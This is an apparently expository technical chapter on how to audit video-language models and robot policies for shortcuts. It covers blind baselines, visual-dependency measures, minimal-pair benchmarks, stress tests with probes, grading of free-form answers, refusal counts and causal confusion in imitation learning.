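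The text of MMR-V's questions can give away the answer without the video. One question asks for a suitable title for the video and offers eleven options. Ten are generic, such as "Navigating Social Standards", and the correct one names an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*.

The pool level concerns repetition within a test. In TimeScope, two videos of different lengths have the same question about what a girl does after getting a cup of coffee, with the same options and answer. An attacker that copies the answer from the nearest earlier question gets the second one right. In an ordinary audit, such copying matters only if the system remembers earlier questions or its developer trained it on part of the test. Repetition also means that a test provides less evidence than its length suggests. In 63 of the benchmarks, at least half the questions were near-duplicates in wording, and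 a draw of 200 questions was typically only as varied as about 32 distinct ones.

### How far to trust the counts

The "frame" level combines two very different attackers, so its results need careful reading. Of the 78 benchmarks with complete results at this level, a single frame came within the tolerance on only 8, while captions did so on 23. Another model wrote the captions, one for each of 32 frames, without knowing the question. Together they can describe much of what happens in the video. If one says "a man stands by a bed" and a later one says "a man lies on the floor", a reader who infers a fall is using the right evidence in a different form. A break by captions shows that a written summary is enough to pass the test, which is a much weaker finding than showing that static cues are enough.

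The order level can be unfair in a similar way. A question about the colour of a car doesn't depend on the order of the frames, and a test made of such questions hasn't failed if shuffling leaves the score alone. All 15 benchmarks that broke at this level make no claim to test order. Song and colleagues therefore recounted with only the attacks that bear on each benchmark's claim. They also varied the tolerance and the reference model:

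| Version of the audit | Break before any frame | Survive every level |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 35 | 38 |
| Tolerance of 3 points | 33 | 45 |
| Tolerance of 8 points | 49 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5 as the reference | 31 | 48 |
| Only attacks that match the claim | 29 | 53 |

In every version, at least a quarter of the benchmarks break before any frame is shown, so that finding is solid. The number that survive ranges from 19 to 53 depending on the version, so an auditor shouldn't put much weight on any one figure. The survivors withstood only these particular attackers, and others might still break them.

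The claim that newer benchmarks break earlier is less certain. Among benchmarks released up to 2024, 19% broke before any frame was shown, compared with 34% of those from 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suggest that developers now use language models to write or refine questions, which can let a model work out the answer from the text alone. That is plausible, but the older group has only 26 benchmarks, 5 of which broke early, so chance could produce a difference this large.

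The results by subject are more useful than the total for choosing a test. Of 18 benchmarks about time, 10 passed every level, but 6 failed with only the answer options provided. The wording of a test can therefore reveal the answers even when the questions are about the order of events.

### Blind scores rise as models improve

Video-MME excludes questions that a leading model of the time could answer without the video. Zhang and colleagues retested it, along with VideoMMMU and MMVU, by giving seven fairly recent models only the questions and answer options. VideoMMMU covers expert material from several disciplines, and MMVU requires college-level knowledge.

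| Benchmark | Guessing | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 25.0% | 47.0% | 48.2% | 58.2% | 44% |
| VideoMMMU | 9.8% | 38.6% | 41.0% | 61.1% | 57% |
| MMVU | 19.8% | 46.6% | 57.1% | 63.4% | 54% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can answer 40% to 60% of the questions from text alone. That counts lucky guesses as answerable questions. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its blind score is k + (1 − k)c, so

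k = (blind score − c) / (1 − c)

The last column gives k. For Video-MME, k ranges from 27% to 44% across the seven models. This is lower than the headline figure but still a large part of the test.

They also compared blind and full-video scores for four models and found that the newer or larger ones often improved mainly on the blind score, while the benefit of adding the video stayed flat or shrank. A rising score on such a test may therefore reflect better general knowledge. Blind baselines also go out of date as models improve, so an auditor should rerun them with the audited model and the strongest model available rather than rely on the figure in the benchmark's original paper.

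Zhang and colleagues sort the correct text-only answers into four kinds. In the first, the wording gives away the answer. For example, one question asks about a cookie after someone has decorated it, and the correct option is "It becomes more colorful". In the second, common knowledge is enough, since people descending a cliff usually rely on a rope. In the third, the model can rule out the wrong options, as in the cooking-oil question. In the fourth, the model gives an answer that fits a typical video, such as one of a cat grooming itself, and the answer happens to be right.

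Common knowledge isn't always a shortcut. It was the most frequent kind of apparent shortcut on VideoMMMU and MMVU, but a test of expertise is supposed to require knowledge. Whether it counts as a shortcut depends on the claim that the auditor wrote down at the start. If a model correctly answers a question about treating an injury without the video, that supports the claim that it knows the right treatment, but not the claim that it can see which injury the patient has.

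The obvious remedy is to remove questions that can be answered without the video. *ReXSonoVQA* (2026), a set of questions about ultrasound procedures, uses blind runs to flag questions for revision. Song and colleagues screened 505,518 questions and released 840 that their attackers found hardest as Video-Index. People scored 55.0% on it with the video and 17.5% without. Claude Opus 5 scored 56.8% with a fixed set of frames and 21.3% without the video.

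But filtering introduces its own bias. Qwen3-VL-8B did much of the screening, and Song and colleagues removed the questions it got right. As a result, it scored just 1.4% without the video, far worse than guessing, so its gain of about 8 points from the video starts from an artificially low base. A filtered test is unfair to the model that did the filtering and is best used on others, as is also true of the image questions that Yang and colleagues collected from GPT-4o's errors.

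### The Visual Dependency Gap

A pair of averages doesn't show which questions need the video. Lee (2026), in *Accuracy Without Grounding*, defines a measure for each question q, the Visual Dependency Gap:

VDG(q) = 1[right with the video] − 1[right with a black screen]

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The gap is therefore +1 if the model is right only with the video, −1 if it is right only with the black screen, and 0 if both results are the same. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

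| | Right with black screen | Wrong with black screen |
|---|---|---|
| Right with video | 45 | 20 |
| Wrong with video | 5 | 30 |

The model's accuracy is 65% with the video and 50% without. The average gap is (20 − 5)/100 = 0.15, which equals the difference between the two accuracies. In the table, 75 questions have a gap of 0: 45 that don't need the video and 30 that the model can't answer either way. An auditor should keep these two groups apart, because only the first shows that the test permits a shortcut.

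Lee applied the measure to twenty models. On 600 Video-MME questions, the average gap for the three main models was between 0.24 and 0.31. It was highest for questions about attributes such as colour, at 0.38 to 0.46, and lowest for "temporal reasoning", at 0.00 to 0.09. Qwen2-VL-7B got 54.5% of the temporal questions right with the video, so its black-screen score must have been at least about 45%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its gap is small largely because it can answer many of the questions without the video, so the questions in a category may not test the skill the category is named after.

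MVBench, a benchmark of short clips with separate tasks, has an even clearer case. With a black screen in place of the video, accuracy was 86% on questions about scene transitions and 28% on questions about changes of state. The correct answers to the change-of-state questions were spread less evenly across the option letters, so a preference for one letter can't explain the difference. Lee's explanation is that the scene-transition questions name the thing they ask about.

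Lee's main conclusion is that a model's accuracy doesn't show how much it relies on the video. On 462 MVBench questions, InternVL2-8B was more accurate than Qwen2-VL-7B. Only InternVL2-8B was correct on 58 questions, and only Qwen2-VL-7B was correct on 28. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.001 for this difference, though Lee reports 0.0003. With a black screen, the two models' accuracy didn't differ significantly (p = 0.53).

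This comparison doesn't quite support the conclusion. A non-significant difference does not show that two scores are equal, since a real difference may be too small for the test to detect. And if the black-screen scores were equal, the more accurate model would also have gained more from the video, so accuracy and reliance would have risen together. To show that two scores are close, an auditor needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference lies within a margin chosen in advance. Lee ran one for a single pair, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-Video, and found their black-screen scores were within 5 points of each other.

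Other results are better evidence that two models with similar accuracy can rely on the video to different degrees. LLaVA-Video had the largest average gap on Video-MME, 0.31, but not the highest accuracy. On a matched set of 547 questions from the same benchmark, InternVL2 scored 60.3% and Qwen2-VL scored 64.4% with the video, a difference that chance could explain, but their scores with a black screen differed clearly. However, when Lee resampled the questions, this combination of results appeared only half the time. The claim still seems likely, but an auditor who wants to show this should calculate each model's gap for every question and test the difference between the gaps directly.

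*DementiaCare-Bench* (2026) uses a similar comparison to label every question in a test. A fixed model, GPT-4o, answers each question with no frames, one frame, shuffled frames and ordered frames. It tries each condition five times with the answer options reordered, and passes only if it is right all five times. The question's label shows the least information GPT-4o needed to pass.

The strict rule keeps out lucky guesses, since the chance of guessing one of four options correctly five times in a row is about 0.1%. But it can mislabel questions as "temporal". Suppose the model fails with one frame or none, and is right 90% of the time with several frames, whether or not they are in order. It has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of passing with ordered frames, and the same chance with shuffled ones. It will therefore pass with ordered frames and fail with shuffled ones about 24% of the time, and the question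 will be labelled "temporal" even though it doesn't require the order. Repeating the runs for questions labelled "temporal" would catch most of these mistakes.

### When the video lowers the score

Removing the video can also improve a model's answers. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* audited four public benchmarks of questions about traffic accidents and found that several open models did about as well without the video, and sometimes better. On one of them, MM-AU, removing the video consistently raised accuracy, and adding frames lowered it.

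The paper reports two figures for each dataset. The Blind Gap is the text-only score minus chance, and the Visual Gain is the full-video score minus the text-only score. On MM-AU the Visual Gain is negative. A model that ignored the video would score the same with or without it, so these models do respond to the video, but on balance it leads them away from correct answers they could have guessed from the text. For a system that reviews accidents, this is arguably worse than a gain of zero.

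A milder form of the problem is common. In the 115-benchmark audit, adding the video lowered the total score on 10 benchmarks. Song and colleagues found that 21% of the reference model's errors they examined were on questions the blind reader had answered correctly. Some of those correct answers would have been lucky guesses, so the figure overstates how often the video caused the error.

### Why more frames help when their order hardly matters

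On the 51 benchmarks where Song and colleagues ran both of their order-level tests, models kept a median of 96% of their full-video accuracy when the frames were shuffled. They kept 78% with only a tenth of the video. Lee found that the order of the frames added almost nothing across sixteen open models, and that sampling from 0.5 to 24 frames per second didn't change this. However, using more frames often raises scores, and Zhou and colleagues found that it also reduces background bias.

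These results are compatible, because shuffling keeps every frame. If a question asks what a man takes out of a drawer, the model needs a frame in which the object is visible. With 8 frames it may have none, and with 128 it probably has several, in whatever order they arrive. The same goes for background bias, since extra frames give the model more views of the person. The following scores come from another model in Song and colleagues' audit:

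| Benchmark | 8 frames | 32 frames | 128 frames | Share of 32-frame score kept after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 60% | 70% | 81% | 105% |
| LVBench (long videos) | 30% | 46% | 58% | 91% |
| TVBench | 51% | 63% | 58% | 48% |
| Vinoground | 80% | 82% | 78% | 66% |

On Video-MME and LVBench, going from 8 to 128 frames adds more than 20 points, and shuffling the frames lowers scores little or not at all. On Vinoground, a two-option test of order, 8 frames are nearly as good as 128, but shuffling the frames cuts the score to about 54%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

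The "share kept" therefore looks high even when a model has lost nearly all of its ability to answer better than chance. On a two-option test, a model that scores 82% and then drops to guessing, which scores about 50%, still keeps 61% of its score. Auditors should subtract the chance score from both scores before calculating the share, or report both scores instead.

The drop on TVBench and Vinoground also shows that at least some models can use frame order when a question depends on it. If shuffling has little effect on a general test, the reason is thus probably more the test's questions than the models' inability to use order. A fall detector needs the order, because frames of someone standing, bending and lying down could come from a fall or, in reverse, from someone getting up. A test that contains only falls and empty rooms would not require it. The auditor has to add clips of people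 getting up and check that shuffling lowers the score on them.

### What an answerable question leaves open

A high blind score shows that a test permits a shortcut, but not that a model used it. A model that could have guessed that the climber is using a rope may still have used the video, and its answer would be the same either way.

Comparing total scores with and without the video doesn't settle this either. On 298 questions from IntPhys 2, a two-option test of whether scenes obey the laws of physics, a model was right on 103 only without the video and on 118 only with it. The two scores differ by about 5 points, which could be chance. But on nearly three quarters of the questions, the model was right in one condition and wrong in the other. Random guessing would have produced this on about half. The video evidently changed many of the model's answers without making them much more accurate.

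A low blind score shows that the model needs something from the video, but it may be relying on the wrong thing. Suppose a model gets 30% of a set of fall questions right without the video and 90% with it. All 60 points could come from the crash mat that appears in every staged fall. The one-frame step can hint at this, because a model that relies on the mat should do nearly as well with one frame that shows it. But a person lying on the floor is also visible in one frame, so an auditor can't tell from the scores alone whether the model is using the mat or the person.

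An auditor can still use the blind results to choose which questions to test further. The best ones are those the model gets right with the video and reliably wrong without it, because its correct answers must depend on something in the frames. To find out what that is, the auditor has to keep the question the same and change the video.

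## Testing video-language models with paired and conflicting videos

A minimal pair keeps the question the same and changes the video as little as possible. For example, two clips might show a person beside a bed, falling in one and sitting down in the other. If the auditor asks whether the person fell, the right answers are "yes" and "no", so a model that relies only on the question or the room can't get both right.

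### Scoring minimal pairs

*A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer et al., 2025) introduced MVP, a benchmark of such pairs. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both videos. Random guessing between two answers therefore succeeds on an average of ½ × ½ = 25% of pairs. A model that always gives both videos the same answer scores 0, even though it answers correctly for half the videos.

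*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes MVP's 55,000 questions as covering first-person and third-person footage, robots and simulated physics. People scored 92.9%, and the best open model at publication scored 40.2%. With the same correction for guessing as the blind scores, the model's result implies that it answered about 20% of the pairs without guessing.

Scores have risen since then, but not to the human level. Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, tested only open models, of up to about 8 billion parameters, with the same prompts and 32 frames per video. The best existing model, PLM-8B, scored 49.0%, and their own best models scored 58.1%, or about 44% after the same correction. They trained their models partly on altered clips whose answers depend on the alteration, so familiarity with this kind of question may explain some of the lead. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* uses a "mini" version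 of MVP with about 5,000 items, so auditors comparing scores should check which version each score comes from.

Physion++ is a harder test in which the two videos of a pair start with the objects in the same places, but a hidden mechanical property differs and changes what happens next. *PhysMind* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, a recent closed model, gets 22.4% of pairs correct, about the same as random guessing, while its own system gets 27.09%. The task requires predicting an outcome, so GPT-5.5's failure may reflect weak physical reasoning more than a shortcut.

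An auditor should report more than the pair score. Suppose a model gets both videos right in 90 of 200 pairs, gives the same answer to both in another 90, and gets both wrong in 20. It is right about 67.5% of the videos but only 45% of the pairs. Random guessing would produce about 50, 100 and 50 pairs in these three groups. The auditor should first examine the 90 pairs with repeated answers, because the model's answer stayed the same when the video changed. If nearly all of those answers are "no fall", the model has a bias that would make it miss falls.

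When a model answers correctly for both videos in a pair, its answer must depend on something that differs between them, but the result doesn't show which difference the model used. Meta FAIR paired MVP's clips automatically from existing datasets, so a pair may differ in more than the event in question. In a set of staged falls, a crash mat that appears only in the fall clips would let a model get every pair right by detecting the mat instead of the fall. The auditor should use pairs in which the mat is in both clips or in neither.

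Making both videos from the same clip gives more control. Kim and colleagues reverse, mirror or re-time clips so that the answer changes while the scene stays the same. A reversed clip of someone opening a rice cooker, for example, shows someone closing it. They also balance the answer options so that a model can't pick the right one from its length or from how likely it seems from the text. Reversal works less well for falls, because a person rising backwards off the floor looks impossible.

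### When the scene and the action disagree

In minimal pairs, the scene doesn't help a model choose the right answer. Other tests use scenes that suggest a wrong answer, as the background swaps did for recognition models and for InternVL3. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *MASH-VLM*, collected real footage for such a test, which avoids editing faults. Their benchmark, UNSCENE, has 719 YouTube videos of actions in unusual places and 601 of places with nobody in them. Existing models reported a boxing ring when shown people boxing in a library. They reported skiing or snowboarding when shown an empty snowy mountain, which is the error that the ski patrol needs to rule out.

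To write the questions, Bae and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo the name of the scene, without the video, and asked which actions were likely there. They also gave it the name of each action and asked for likely scenes. They then asked the model being tested two yes-or-no questions, one about the true label and one about a plausible false label, and gave credit only when it got both right. As with MVP, random guessing scores 25% and always answering "yes" scores 0.

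| Model | Action, nobody present | Action, unusual place | Scene, unusual place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-ChatGPT | 15.3% | 5.8% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| VideoChat2 | 30.8% | 42.0% | 51.0% | 41.3% |
| ST-LLM | 24.8% | 44.4% | 36.3% | 35.2% |
| MASH-VLM | 54.9% | 38.4% | 80.3% | 57.9% |

Bae and colleagues designed MASH-VLM to reduce these errors. Its language model blocks direct exchange between features that describe appearance and features that describe change over time. It also adjusts their positions in the input so that neither kind is closer to the text. Blocking the exchange raised the average from 42.1% to 45.4%, and adjusting the positions raised it to 57.9%.

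MASH-VLM identified actions in unusual places less often than two older models did, a weakness that matters for background bias but doesn't show in the average. Most of its advantage comes from naming the scene correctly and from not reporting actions in empty places. The second column is the relevant one for an auditor who needs a model to recognise falls in unexpected places.

UNSCENE also lacks matched clips of the same actions in their usual places. A model that fails to recognise kicking on a basketball court might fail on a football pitch too, in which case the court didn't cause the failure. An auditor building a similar set should film or collect both versions. The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

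### Signals that never arrive and signals that lose out

Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, tested 12 models on the REVEAL benchmark, which uses five kinds of altered or misleading input, though not every model on every test. Neither of the models discussed below is its developer's latest.

| Test | What the model receives | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-nano |
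|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera motion | A still scene with a simulated pan, tilt or zoom | 98% | 24.3% | 13.7% |
| Combining frames | Mostly black frames, each showing different strips of the picture | 97% | 11% | 35% |
| False claims | A self-described expert's untrue statement about the video | 89.6% | 78.9% | 48.1% |
| Language shortcuts | A cooking video with its steps in an unusual order | 94.9% | 69.1% | 24.5% |
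| Expected events | Everyday footage with cuts, shuffled frames or mixed scenes | 97% | 30.6% | 9.3% |

The second row gives the share of originally correct answers that were still correct after the change. The human scores come from five students working on small samples, sometimes only 25 items.

Random guessing would score 16.7% on camera motion and 50% on false claims. Sethuraman and colleagues interpret scores below those levels as signs of a systematic bias. The evidence for this is weak on camera motion, because a guessing model could easily score anywhere from 13% to 20% even if the test had used all 500 clips in that part of the benchmark. On false claims, ten of eleven models scored between 25.5% and 48.1%, and most of those scores are too low to be due to chance.

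These results still don't show that the models defer to the user, because the test contains no true claims, as Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two models each agree with 60% of false claims. The first also agrees with 95% of true claims, so its answers depend partly on whether the claim is true. The second agrees with 60% of true claims, so its answers carry no information about the video. An auditor should include equal numbers of true and false claims and report the difference between the two agreement rates, which is 35 points for the first model and 0 for the second.

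REVEAL mainly distinguishes between two reasons for a wrong answer. In an encoding failure, the features the language model receives don't contain the relevant information. In a prior override, the information is there, but the model follows its expectations or the user's words instead. To tell these apart, Sethuraman and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B at six stages between the video encoder and the last layers of the language model.

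One probe classified videos as playing forwards or backwards, where chance is 50%. It was right 73.1% of the time at the encoder and 67.9% at layer 9 of the language model, but only 51.4% at layer 18, so the signal reached the language model and was then lost. Another probe classified four camera motions, where chance is 25%. It scored 39.3% at the encoder and between 32% and 37% afterwards, so this signal was already weak at the encoder.

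Kim and colleagues provide stronger evidence for the distinction because they also changed the training. On clips that differed in playback speed, a probe on the V-JEPA encoder chose the correct answer out of three 86.7% of the time. The full model, trained on ordinary captions and questions, scored 33.7%, about chance, and gave the same answer for a clip and its re-timed version 89% of the time. After training with questions about altered clips, the model scored 92.8%. With SigLIP, an encoder that processes frames separately, the probe scored only about 36%, and the model scored 34.8% at the same stage of training and 55.7% by the end.

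The distinction matters to an auditor because the two failures need different fixes. If the encoder doesn't capture whether a person is moving up or down, rewriting the prompt won't make the system a reliable fall detector. The developer needs a different encoder, or perhaps a higher frame rate. If the encoder does capture the direction, training the language model further may be enough, and a different prompt might help in the meantime.

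But probes need access to the model's activations, and a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form. REVEAL has encoder-to-output probe results for only two of its five tests. For the other three, Sethuraman and colleagues rely on the structure of the encoder, how much the model attends to the video, and how its outputs change. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) extends probing to minimal pairs. It probes frozen video encoders on MVP's clips and still requires the probe to be right on both videos in a pair.

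With black-box access, an auditor can ask the model about the same fact neutrally. If the model correctly says that the person is getting up, but agrees with a user who claims to have seen a fall, it did get the information from the video. If it answers wrongly however the question is worded, either explanation is possible.

Sethuraman and colleagues used another black-box comparison to test how well models combine frames. They cut a picture into quarters and showed the quarters either one after another or together in a grid. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40% on the sequence and 76% on the grid, while people scored 84% and 96%. The grid looks much more like an ordinary picture, so unfamiliar input may account for part of the model's gap.

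### Misleading moments in long videos

In a long video, one striking moment can suggest an answer that later events contradict. For example, a camera in a care home might record someone stumbling, grabbing a rail, and walking on. A model that relies on the stumble will answer "yes" when asked whether the person fell.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Bias in MLLM for Long Video Understanding*, built a benchmark of 320 such questions, S-MME, alongside a proposed remedy called CLEAR. The videos average 15 minutes. In 148 cases the wording suggests a wrong answer, and in 172 a short, noticeable segment does. People checked that each case meets three conditions:

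1. The full video supports exactly one answer.
2. The misleading part alone, whether the wording or the segment, isn't enough to find that answer.
3. That part makes one particular wrong option plausible.

The third condition identifies the tempting option in advance, so the auditor can count how often a model picks it. The last column below shows that rate divided by the model's total error rate.

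| | Correct | Tempting option | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.2% | 3.2% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.2% | 16.1% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 20.5% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.5% | 44.0% | 55% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 9.5% | 59.1% | 65% |

If each question has four options, a model whose errors were spread evenly over the three wrong ones would choose the tempting option in a third of its errors. The two small models clearly choose it more often than that. Gemini 1.5 Pro makes many errors, but their distribution shows hardly any sign of this shortcut. Both closed models in the comparison are long out of date.

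Even for the small models, the count of tempting answers leaves their cause uncertain. LLaVA-Video received 64 frames, or about one every 14 seconds for an average video, so the decisive event may have fallen between two frames, leaving the model with only the misleading segment. Liang and colleagues found that adding frames raised accuracy faster than it reduced the choice of tempting options, so missing evidence is probably not the whole explanation. S-MME marks the part of each video that contains sufficient evidence, so an auditor can check whether the sampled frames include it. The auditor should count tempting answers separately for videos where the sampled frames include that evidence.

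### Whether an answer depends on the event's frames

Some systems return the time of an event, which looks like proof that the model found it. The usual score is the overlap between the predicted and annotated intervals, divided by the total time they cover. If the event runs from 13.2 to 23.7 seconds and the model answers 15 to 25, the overlap is 8.7 seconds out of 11.8, or 0.74. On benchmarks, a score of 0.5 or more usually counts as correct.

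A model can correctly answer some questions about when an event happens without locating the event in the video. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Accuracy Is Not Evidence* that always answering "the first ten seconds" got two thirds as many questions right as Qwen2.5-VL-7B did. After they trained that model on 2,400 annotated timestamps, it returned a time interval for 78% of completely black videos, up from 12%.

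Their test keeps the answer fixed and measures how likely the model finds it. Let ℓ(x) be the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the annotated interval, given video x. The auditor blacks out the frames of the event to get x_E, and as many frames elsewhere to get a placebo, x_O. Then

d_E = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x_E)

d_O = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x_O)

ψ = d_E − d_O

If ℓ is −0.5 for the original video, −0.9 without the event and −0.6 without the other frames, then d_E is 0.4, d_O is 0.1 and ψ is 0.3. When ℓ falls equally in both cases, ψ is zero, however large the fall. Jin and colleagues define Γ as the average change in ψ after training, over the questions that the model gets right both before and after. Two training runs of the same recipe can differ by up to about 0.23 by chance, so the researchers ignore smaller changes.

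| Further training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Change in accuracy | Γ |
|---|---|---|
| On annotated timestamps | +9.4 points | −0.09 |
| TimeZero | +19.8 points | −0.08 |
| Time-R1 | +12.2 points | +0.02 |
| VideoChat-R1 | +20.1 points | +0.05 |
| On ψ itself, with a limit on the placebo drop | +4.4 points | +1.63 |

The first four models became much more accurate without depending more on the event's frames. The last row shows that the measure can detect a large change. But a Γ near zero doesn't mean that a model ignores the video, because the original model already had a ψ of about 0.2. When Jin and colleagues moved the event to another part of the video, the predictions of the three publicly released models (TimeZero, Time-R1 and VideoChat-R1) followed it 15 to 21 points more often than the original model's did. Part of their improvement therefore comes from finding events.

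Calculating ψ requires the model's probability for a given answer, which many commercial services don't provide. Jin and colleagues also use a version that needs only the answers. If accuracy is a_E with the event blacked out and a_O with other frames blacked out, the evidence share is 1 − a_E/a_O. Accuracies of 14% and 45% would give 69%, the figure for the original model. After training on timestamps, the share fell by 14.7 points, so this simpler test showed a loss even though the change in Γ was within the range of chance.

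The black frames can be a clue, since the gap they leave might reveal the right interval. Jin and colleagues therefore repeated the test with frames from another video in place of the black ones, and the results in the table held. They chose the placebo frames at random, but an auditor would do better to remove one continuous block, so that both edits leave the same kind of gap.

### Scoring free-form answers

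A video-language model's written answer, such as that someone "ends up on the carpet", is harder to score than a recognition model's label. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem but can make the task easier. When REVEAL removed a step from a video, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct sequence from four options 70% of the time, but only 38% of its written summaries correctly left out the removed step. People scored 82% on the multiple-choice questions and 78% on the summaries.

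Most researchers have another language model grade the text. Bae and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate descriptions from 0 to 5, and MASH-VLM averaged 3.3. On actions in unusual places it scored 2.8, the same as ST-LLM. An auditor can't tell from a rating of 2.8 whether a description was vague or named the wrong action. REVEAL's grader gave half marks to partial or unsupported answers, and Sethuraman and colleagues then counted those answers as correct. *From Priors to Perception* (2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate the quality of a model's reasoning from 1 to 5, but a well-written explanation may not describe what produced the answer.

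For an audit, separate yes-or-no judgements are more useful than a rating:

1. Before testing, write down the true event and the tempting one for each clip, with examples of wording that counts as each.
2. Have the grader decide separately whether the answer asserts the true event and whether it asserts the tempting one. Don't tell the grader which version of the clip the answer describes.
3. Report four counts: true event only, tempting event only, both, and neither.
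4. Have two people grade a random sample from each version of the clips, and compare their judgements with the grader's.

The hand-graded sample allows a correction. Suppose the grader finds the tempting event in 20% of answers. In the sample it catches 90% of the answers that really assert it and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The corrected rate is

(0.20 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 17.6%

The auditor should make this correction separately for the original and altered clips, because a grader that makes more mistakes on one version can create a false difference between the two or hide a real one.

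### Separating the effect of the prompt

The wording of a prompt can change how much the video affects a model's output. Sethuraman and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B's output for real videos with its output for random noise, using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The divergence was 1.98 with neutral prompts. With prompts that assumed an answer, it was 0.10, so the model's output was almost the same for real videos and noise. They measured this on only one model.

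Osmanli, Cheng and Gong (2026), in *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals*, put three families of prompts to the same 1,560 clips, each in an original version and three altered ones, and recommend reporting results by prompt and by alteration. An audit can follow the same pattern:

1. Choose about five neutral wordings before testing, including some that real users would write.
2. Run every wording on both versions of every clip.
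3. Calculate the paired difference for each wording, then report the average and the worst result. Reporting only the best wording would hide failures that users will encounter.
4. Test leading wordings separately, with true and false claims in equal numbers.

The third step matters because a wording can lower accuracy on both versions equally, which doesn't indicate a shortcut. If accuracy falls from 80% on the original videos to 70% on the altered ones with one wording, and from 60% to 50% with another, the alteration lowers accuracy by 10 points with both wordings.

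### Telling caution from habitual refusal

Declining to answer when the video is black does not show that a model relies on the video, because recognising a black screen is much easier than recognising that the crucial seconds are missing. In REVEAL, GPT-5-nano correctly declined on 56.8% of blank videos and Gemini 2.5 Pro on only 9.3%, but on real videos with reordered steps, Gemini scored 69.1% and GPT-5-nano 24.5%. Jin and colleagues trained a model that almost never answered a black video, yet its Γ was close to zero.

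The auditor can test the harder case by running each clip in three versions: complete, without the event, and without an equally long stretch of other footage. For a fall, the frames of the person lying on the floor afterwards also have to go, since they show the outcome. Suppose two models decline at these rates:

| | Complete | Fall removed | Other footage removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 70% | 8% |
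| Model B | 65% | 70% | 70% |

A and B decline to answer at similar rates on clips without the fall. The other columns show that A declines when the evidence is missing, while B declines most of the time regardless of input.

Leaving out refusals also distorts accuracy. If model B declines 65 of 100 complete clips and is right about 33 of the remaining 35, its accuracy is 94% on the clips it answered but only 33% on all the clips. The audit should report correct, wrong and declined answers as three separate counts. How to treat declined answers depends on the intended use. If a declined clip goes to a nurse who checks the room, it takes some of the nurse's time, but if the system does nothing after declining, it misses any fall the clip shows.

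## Testing agents that act on what they see

When a robot reaches for the wrong object, its camera moves, the object may tip over, and every later frame shows the result, whereas a recognition model that mislabels a clip doesn't change the rest of the clip. The model that chooses the robot's movements is called a policy. Developers often train policies by imitation. People operate the robot, and the policy learns to predict their actions from the camera footage.

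*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) is an early description of the shortcut problem in policies that act on what they see. In its example, a light on a car's dashboard comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on recordings that show the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. It will do well on other recordings, because braking lasts for many frames and the light is on in nearly all of them. When the policy drives the car, it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. Hiding the dashboard removes this shortcut, so a policy can drive better with less information.

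An open-loop test runs the model on recordings, so its output has no effect on the next frame. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change what it sees next. Only the closed-loop test exposes the brake-light policy, but it also makes low scores harder to interpret, because errors accumulate. If a policy goes wrong on 1% of steps and can never recover, it gets through 100 steps without an error in 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of episodes. The real figure may be lower, since each mistake leads to situations that the demonstrations never covered. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless the auditor also knows what the robot did when it failed.

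An agent sometimes performs a complete routine from another scene instead of the task it was given. Xing and colleagues instructed three robot policies to put a spoon on a towel. All three went to pick up a Coke can, a task that occurs only in a different sub-dataset of their training data.

### Pairing a camera angle with a task

To show that a correlation in the training data causes this behaviour, Xing and colleagues created one themselves. They used a simulated robot arm that always had to put a bowl on a red plate, but they varied the bowl's starting position. Half of the training data paired a range of camera angles with one set of starting positions, and the other half paired different angles with different positions. At test time they swapped the pairings. A policy that relied on the camera angle would reach for the position paired with that angle in training, even though the bowl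 was visibly somewhere else.

The researchers measured each policy's success rate on the swapped pairings and had people score how strongly it tended to do the wrong task. When the camera angles varied little within each half and differed a lot between the halves, all three policies relied completely on the shortcut and never succeeded. One of them, Physical Intelligence's vision-language-action model π0, had already learned from large robot datasets, so broad earlier training did not prevent the problem.

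As the researchers made the two halves more alike, the policies stopped using the shortcut before they learned to do the task. For a while, then, the success rate was zero whether or not a policy still followed the camera angle.

In one experiment, researchers increased the number of camera angles from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own angle, and the success rate of a small vision-language-action model fell to zero. The angle now identified the exact task, whereas before it had identified only which half of the data the task came from.

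They then repeated the test on a real robot arm with two cameras. A tissue bag and a snack bag lay on the table in every demonstration. In 20 demonstrations recorded by the left camera, the instruction was to put the tissue bag on the plate, and in 20 recorded by the right camera, it was to put the snack bag there. From these, π0 learned to use the camera view to decide which bag to move. When it received each instruction with the other camera's view, it succeeded in 20% of trials, and its shortcut score was 0.6, where 0 means no sign of the shortcut.

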